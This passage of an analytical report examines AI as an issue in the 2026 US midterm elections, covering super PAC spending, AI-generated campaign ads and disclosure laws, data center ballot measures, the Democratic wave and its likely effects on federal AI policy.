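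If the polls were right, Democrats had been spending most of their money on the weaker message. But the trust question was about who would be tough on executives, which suits Democrats better than a question about who would manage AI well. Respondents may also have said the issue mattered because the pollster had just raised it.

Curi described the purchase as one of a few key tests of whether anxiety about AI would sway votes, but it was a poor test. The ads came five days before the election, after many people had voted early, and spending averaged $1 million a district. Democrats were already trying to win these seats in a good year for their party, so a victory in any of them could have many explanations.

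The purchase is more useful as evidence of what one Democratic group thought would work. The group could choose any AI message after the September alarm, and its ads attacked a vote from May 2025, which they could have done even if Coxon had never resigned. The ads did not mention extinction, superintelligence or the attack on Hugging Face.

Tomorrow Together had moved into Senate races six days earlier, with $2.5 million in ads against Husted in Ohio and Roger Marshall in Kansas, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026). The Ohio ads had a lot of competition. The Wesleyan Media Project found that candidates and outside groups had spent just over $100 million on that race in the two weeks to 11 October.

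### The AI networks hold back

Leading the Future and Public First spent far less in the fall than the $50.7 million they had put into the primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races and Public First $1.1 million, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis. Public First had spent nothing on those races until a few days earlier.

| Group | Known spending on the general election | Main use |
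|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $7.4 million by 26 October | Mostly safe seats, and support for Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina |
| Tomorrow Together | $6.5 million announced in late October | Ads against six Republican incumbents |
| Public First | $1.1 million by 26 October | Candidates who favor AI regulation |
| Alliance for a Better Future | At least $1 million | The Michigan ad for Mike Rogers |

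Leading the Future spent about 31% of its money, or roughly $2.3 million, on competitive races. All of that went to the race of Graham, a Republican facing a serious Democratic challenger. These totals exclude the last week before the election, and the network had reported $34 million in cash, so it could have spent much more by the vote.

By contrast, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts nearly three quarters of the money in competitive races, in a post-election count that combines AI groups with the much richer crypto groups. Unless the AI networks spent on a huge scale in the final days, most of the money in those races came from crypto.

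Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the AI industry had realized it was unpopular. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." In North Carolina's 1st district, an ad criticized Republican Laurie Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's backing, according to Tech Oversight. In a poll of Iowa, Michigan and Ohio commissioned by the pro-safeguards group Guardrails Alliance, about three quarters of likely voters said such backing would make them less likely to support a candidate.

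Public First also held back, although it had little reason to fear voters, most of whom agreed with it about safeguards. It may have had less money left after spending heavily on Alex Bores in the New York primary. Leading the Future had another reason for caution. It wants allies in both parties, and spending in the races that decide control of Congress makes enemies in one of them. A donation in a safe seat can win a future lawmaker's goodwill with little political risk.

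The timing of the retreat is also uncertain. It was clear by October, but Sledge traces it to the New York primary in June, well before Coxon's resignation. The events of September may have given the networks another reason to keep quiet, but there is no good evidence that they changed the networks' plans.

Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesperson for the rival group Public First, claimed that Leading the Future was "going dark" and losing its biggest backers. Leading the Future did not answer Sledge's questions. Its spending was already hard to follow. Since December, its Republican affiliate had reported paying $17.4 million to a single Delaware company for everything from media placement to consulting, and its Democratic affiliate had paid $21.3 million to another. The Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission in May that these payments hid the real vendors. Leading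 the Future has called its tactics legal, and the commission did not have enough members to act on the complaint.

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the networks' ads often did not mention AI. One Leading the Future affiliate praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA," Trump's political movement. Another praised Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior." Public First's affiliates ran similar ads in Texas for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred.

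This makes sense if the aim is to have allies in Congress, because the ad only has to get the candidate elected. It also makes a win or loss by one of these candidates very weak evidence of what voters thought about AI.

### Ads made with AI

An AI-generated ad contains images, voices or video made with AI, and can be on any subject. The Wesleyan Media Project found 220 such videos through 11 October, with more than $137 million spent on them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). In the 2024 campaigns, it had detected less than $50,000 in spending on AI-generated ads.

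The Wesleyan Media Project counts ads that carry an AI disclaimer, ads that journalists or AdImpact have identified as AI-made, and other likely cases that its own staff flag and confirm. It then adds up AdImpact's estimates of the spending on each ad. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes this method and gives the earlier totals, which were 33 ads and about $20 million in May, and 164 ads and just under $80 million in early September.

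The researchers call their $137 million figure an undercount because nobody can reliably spot every use of AI. But it also includes the full spending on an ad whose only AI content was a stock shot of a handshake. The figure is therefore a reasonable minimum for spending on ads with some AI in them, but a poor measure of how much deception voters saw.

Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, thinks Republican voters are more tolerant of such ads because their leaders have praised the technology. Republicans told Axios (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026) that AI-generated ads were cheaper and easier to make than ordinary commercials. The same is true for Democrats, so cost alone cannot explain the gap.

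Some of the ads showed opponents saying things they never said. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign showed a fake James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that Van Orden, in western Wisconsin, posted a series of AI ads about his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, who sent him a cease-and-desist order. Van Orden was also one of the four Republicans Tomorrow Together attacked for voting to block state AI rules.

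Several campaign ads in Michigan used AI before the fall. The Senate Republicans' campaign committee made a video-game-style ad about the Democrats running for the Senate. In the Republican primary for governor, Perry Johnson, a 78-year-old businessman, used AI to show himself dodging punches from his rival John James. Another candidate, Aric Nesbitt, who later dropped out, released an ad in June showing him driving a tractor toward Governor Gretchen Whitmer after she had fallen.

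### Weak disclosure laws

Nesbitt's ad followed Michigan's disclosure rule but turned the disclosure into a joke. A fake version of Dana Nessel, the state's Democratic attorney general, told viewers that the law required her to say the video was AI-generated. The rule did not prevent Nesbitt from showing the invented scene. By mid-July, Hermani reported, AI ads in the state had led to only one campaign finance complaint.

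No federal rule governs AI in political ads (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*), so voters' protection depends on where they live. Hermani put the number of states with rules at 31 or more, while FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cited a count of at least 29. Kansas and Missouri require no disclosure, although AI ads ran in both (Higginbotham, 2026, *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri*). The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Texas lawmakers considered a disclosure bill in 2025, but it did not become law.

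New York requires a label on AI campaign ads, but Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, ran one without it. In the ad, AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, stroll through a park and make themselves look bad. The state Democratic Party had complained to the Board of Elections about Blakeman's AI ads in August. In late September the video still did not mention AI, according to *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026).

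Nationally, more than 70% of the AI ads the Wesleyan researchers found had no disclaimer. Many were legal because they ran where no rule required one.

Democrats tried to use Republicans' AI ads against them, suggesting that the videos were typical of a party that "doesn't care about the truth," according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026). Talarico answered Paxton's video by pointing out that he had tried to ban AI deepfakes. Voters were likely to be receptive to such criticism, since 85% of Americans in a March Marist poll expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

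Democrats also used AI ads, though less than Republicans did. By early September, pro-Democratic sponsors accounted for 11% of the AI ads in the Wesleyan count and 14% of the spending, or about $11 million. Ridout also described a risk in the Democrats' argument. Some voters who see many fakes decide to believe nothing, and they would not believe a Democrat's correction either.

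## The result of 3 November and its effect on AI policy

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, by wider margins than almost anyone had forecast. They gained nine Senate seats, which gives them 56 of the 100, counting independents who side with them. By 22 November they had at least 258 of the 435 House seats, the largest majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). They also gained six governorships. Republicans control both chambers until the new Congress takes over on 3 January 2027.

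Democrats won Senate races in Texas, South Carolina and Mississippi. Franzen (2026) noted in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they also won in Kansas, for the first time since 1932. They also won House seats that had once looked safely Republican, according to CBS News' *Democrats have now flipped over 40 House seats* (2026).

In early September, Brookings expected the Democrats to gain 25 to 30 House seats, for reasons that did not include AI. They gained at least 15 more than that. AI could explain some of the difference, but so could the war in Iran, record diesel prices and Trump's approval rating, which had fallen to 31% by mid-October.

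The polls also suggest that the September warnings had a limited effect on the national vote. Democrats led by 11 points in the Quinnipiac poll released on 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and won the national House vote by about 14. Even if AI caused the entire gain of about 3 points, which is very unlikely, most of the lead existed before the warnings. An effect from anger about data centers is harder to rule out, because that anger had been building since the spring and would already have been reflected in the 11-point lead.

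### What voters said about their reasons

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major factor in how they voted. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to which groups spent money on AI politics and why, cites the figure from Politico. It is the best evidence that AI mattered to many voters, and it is much higher than AI's low place in the October issue rankings would suggest.

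But the question covered AI and data centers together, so someone who feared extinction and someone who wanted a lower electricity bill could give the same answer. Voters could also call several issues a major factor. Most importantly, the figure does not measure how many people voted differently because of AI. A lifelong Democrat who worries about AI could truthfully call it a major factor even if they would have voted for the same candidate anyway.

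A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on election day asked only about data centers. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 42% of registered voters in the poll said limiting data center construction was very important or the most important issue to them. That is a large share for an issue that hardly existed in national politics two years earlier, but it is half the 84% who had called the economy very important in October.

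Trump was a more obvious influence on the vote than AI. In the Associated Press's voter poll, about 40% of respondents said they meant their vote as a protest against him, and under 20% said they meant it to show support.

### The four House races with October ads

All four House Republicans whom Tomorrow Together attacked in late October, in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, lost their seats. The two senators it attacked, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, also lost.

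Republicans were losing swing seats all over the country, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the national shift against the party.

A better test would compare these four districts with similar ones where nobody advertised about AI. If the four Republicans lost more support than their colleagues in those districts, the ads might have contributed. Even then, Tomorrow Together chose its targets because it thought they were beatable, so they may have been weaker candidates to begin with.

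### Data center measures

The local votes on data centers are much stronger evidence. By Gage's count, voters voted against the industry on 40 of 41 measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

The measures varied in strictness. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) describes all 40 as halting data centers, imposing moratoria or banning them. But the Semafor report it quotes includes a measure from Perry, Ohio, that only put financial and operational conditions on very large data centers whose owners want tax breaks. Edgewater, Florida, by contrast, wrote a ban into its city charter.

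These questions had no party label on the ballot, so the Democratic wave explains their results less easily than it explains the House races. High Democratic turnout may have helped some of the measures, but a 40 to 1 record also required many Republican votes.

The 41 places are not a random sample of the country. A measure usually reaches the ballot because residents or local officials are already unhappy, often about a particular project. The results show that data centers are extremely unpopular where people are fighting them, but not that they are unpopular everywhere. The results also don't show whether data centers changed how these voters voted for Congress, and they have nothing to do with how fast companies should develop frontier AI.

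On the morning after the vote, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the data center capacity planned in the United States (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

### Why a high win rate can mean very little

The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, told one newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated Fairshake's races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to supporting losing candidates.

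Any group that backs 45 candidates in safe seats and five in close races can lose all five close races and still announce a 90% success rate, even though the other 45 candidates would have won without its money.

Attacking weak incumbents in a wave year has the same problem. The AI groups' records look like this:

| Group | What it wants | Record in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | A light national framework | Lost in South Carolina's Senate race, Montana's 1st district and North Carolina's 1st; won safe seats and Florida's 25th |
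| Public First | Safeguards, with allies in both parties | Four Democrats won; one of five Republicans won |
| Tomorrow Together | Regulation, through Democrats | All six targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Safeguards, and less industry money in politics | All five targets lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Safeguards, through Republicans | All three Senate candidates lost |

These are the candidates Gage names. Gage combines the records of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance as "11 for 11," but both groups opposed Husted, so they had ten different targets between them. Gage also treats the Alliance for a Better Future as an ally of the industry, but it campaigns for safeguards, so its defeats, including Mike Rogers's in Michigan, should count as losses for the pro-safeguards side.

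Party explains these results far better than AI does. Among the table's 24 candidates, 17 of the 18 Republicans lost and five of the six Democrats won. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right 22 times. Guessing that whoever the safeguards groups supported or the industry opposed would win would have been right only 16 times. The table leaves out the Republicans whom Leading the Future backed in safe seats, so it exaggerates how badly Republicans did overall, but the comparison between the two guesses is still useful.

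In Florida's 25th district, for example, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. If AI money had decided the race, the result would have been a victory for the industry's side, but no one described the night that way.

The wave cannot explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic incumbent in California's 34th district whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. Of the results listed, his defeat may offer the best support for the view that the money worked, but it was one race, and incumbents lose for many reasons.

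The South Carolina Senate race was Leading the Future's largest bet of the general election. The group spent $3.2 million supporting Darline Graham, according to federal filings, or $4.8 million, according to press reports. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. Data centers may well have hurt Graham, but Democrats also won in Kansas and Mississippi that night.

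Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). But most of the Republicans that Public First backed had also lost, and its side had spent more. By 6 November, super PACs that wanted safeguards or opposed the industry had spent $44.4 million over the whole cycle, compared with $27.9 million for those favoring light regulation.

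Still, these records may influence politicians even if the money did not influence voters. Candidates had reason to fear Leading the Future after its attacks on Alex Bores in New York. They have less reason to fear it now that it has lost its most visible races, whatever caused those losses.

### How much AI mattered

Hashim, editor of the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded on 4 November that this had not been "the AI election." He wrote that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

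Other writers thought the issue mattered more. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought that anger over data centers had contributed to the Democratic victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, wrote that technology policy was no longer a side issue and that candidates now had to take a position on it.

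These views conflict less than they seem to, because an issue can help a party without deciding the election. If AI and data centers added one point to the Democrats' national margin, the party would still have won the House easily without that point, but it might have lost a few of its closest seats. Hashim's conclusion best fits the evidence on the national result. Chow's is plausible for particular races, especially where electricity bills had become a campaign issue, but nothing published so far measures the size of the effect.

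### Hearings and subpoenas

The new majorities can investigate without Trump's consent. Democrats will chair every committee from January, and committees can hold hearings, demand documents and issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over records). CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026) predicted a clash with the administration over congressional oversight.

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda. It expects Democrats to ask about:

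- the Commerce Department's decisions on exporting advanced AI chips;
- how the Pentagon uses AI in planning, and whether its relations with frontier companies have affected what it buys;
- staff and budget cuts at the agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks;
- the government's own AI testing center, which the administration has renamed twice;
- how companies test frontier models before release and monitor them afterward.

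A law firm that sells help with investigations has a reason to predict many of them. But the prediction is credible, because new majorities nearly always investigate a president from the other party, and there is much to ask this administration about. For example, it still had not published its voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Committees could also request OpenAI's records of the attack on Hugging Face, which outsiders know about mainly from METR's six days at the company.

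Companies will probably comply with subpoenas more readily than the administration. If an official refuses one, Congress can vote to hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. Congress can sue instead, but a lawsuit often takes longer than the two years between elections. A company can't claim executive privilege and usually doesn't want a public fight with the people writing its regulations.

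WilmerHale also advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress and state officials. This makes the White House accord of 29 September more important than it was when the companies signed it. A committee can ask each chief executive under oath who the company's independent auditor is and what it found, even though no court can enforce the promise to hire one.

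By mid-November, Democrats were already investigating the Commerce Department's approval of sales of Nvidia's AI chips to Chinese companies, amid reports that the department had paused a separate investigation into suspected smuggling. Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two committees that handle taxes and trade, opened the inquiry while their party was still in the minority and could only request documents, which it will be able to demand in January.

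The new Senate can also vote on its own to create the select committee on AI that Ruben Gallego requested in September. It can reject Trump's nominees, which gives senators a way to get answers from anyone he appoints to run AI policy.

### The votes needed for a federal law

Passing a law is much harder, because Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. If every Democrat voted to override, 32 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

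A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate before it can reach Trump. Hashim points out that Democrats, with 56 seats, need four Republicans. Two possible supporters are Josh Hawley, who cosponsored a testing bill, and Todd Young, who asked the White House for more oversight in September. Neither has promised to vote for a Democratic bill.

Several bills from the outgoing Congress could serve as starting points:

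| Bill | Sponsors | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Federal rules for frontier AI, with some preemption of state laws |
| Testing bill | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Compulsory testing before deployment |
| Shutdown bill | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Part of a system for cutting off dangerous models |
| Superintelligence ban | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | No development of superintelligence |
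| Data center moratorium | Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | A halt to construction |

All of these bills expire when the old Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The first three have sponsors from both parties, which makes them more likely to get 60 votes in the Senate. Scott Wiener, who wrote both the frontier AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 and the one he signed in 2025, will join the House as a Democrat from San Francisco.

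Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with tough safety standards, compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and narrower preemption. He thinks strict liability for developers or a data center moratorium might even be possible.

Hashim's prediction that Trump would sign is the weakest part of his argument. He reasons that Trump hates losing, may get rid of the advisers who gave him bad advice, and will face less resistance from AI companies that are preparing for a possible Democratic president. All of this is possible, but he wrote it the morning after the vote, and of Trump's remarks later in November, some supported the prediction and others undercut it. Democrats may not want a compromise either. Some could prefer to send Trump a strict bill, let him veto it, and campaign against the veto in 2028.

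Preemption of state AI laws is the most likely basis for a deal, since it is what the White House and much of the industry have wanted most. Democrats could agree to override some state laws in return for federal rules with real penalties. The election made that trade harder for them, because their party now holds most of the governorships and many of those governors have their own AI policies. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to survive, though she thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

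Democrats could also put pressure on Trump by attaching a modest AI measure to a spending bill he needs, since the government cannot spend money that Congress has not approved. Republicans tried something similar with preemption in 2025 and failed twice, but preemption was unpopular. A reporting requirement for serious AI incidents would be easier to defend.

### The 2028 contenders after the election

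In August, Otterbein and Thompson asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates about Sanders's call for a pause, and only one answered directly. Curi reported that by the end of October, Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris, Pete Buttigieg, Jon Ossoff and Ocasio-Cortez were all talking about AI more than before. An official at Reset Tech, which commissioned the research, told her that AI had looked like a "jump ball" between the parties but that Democrats were now gaining an advantage.

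They agree that AI companies need stricter rules, but in a primary they would argue over which ones. Newsom can point to California's laws and to his experts' plan for licensed inspectors and emergency shutdowns. Harris wants a slowdown and a treaty, and Buttigieg wants a regulator like those for aviation and nuclear power. Ocasio-Cortez is best known on this subject for her data center bill. Ossoff and Josh Shapiro both won in November after calling for outside inspection of AI companies, so the position did not obviously hurt either of them.

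On 5 December, CNN published an article on what the Democratic presidential contenders for 2028 would do about AI. Two days later, NBC News reported that they were still working out their positions. Political Wire's *Democratic Presidential Contenders Study Up On AI* (2026) quotes NBC's view that AI "looks to be a defining issue in the next campaign."

The Republican field is more divided. Vice President JD Vance said in September that the companies' requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse," and Stokel-Walker finds that his views have been remarkably consistent since a speech in Paris in February 2025. Vance thinks heavy regulation would help China and protect the biggest companies from smaller rivals. He also presents himself as a populist who distrusts large corporations, and he will find it difficult to reconcile that with light regulation. CBS News reported that he had a role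 in Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and Democrats investigating the company's sales to China are likely to bring that up.

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has taken nearly the opposite position and is among the loudest Republican supporters of state regulation. Curi describes the party as caught between voters who worry about AI and a president who embraces the industry. Trump cannot run again in 2028, so Republican candidates will have to decide how much of his AI policy to keep.

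If an AI bill reaches the Senate floor in 2027, the senators among the Democratic contenders (Ossoff, Mark Kelly, Gallego and Chris Murphy) will have to vote on it before the first primaries, while Newsom, Harris and Buttigieg can wait to see how it turns out before taking a position.
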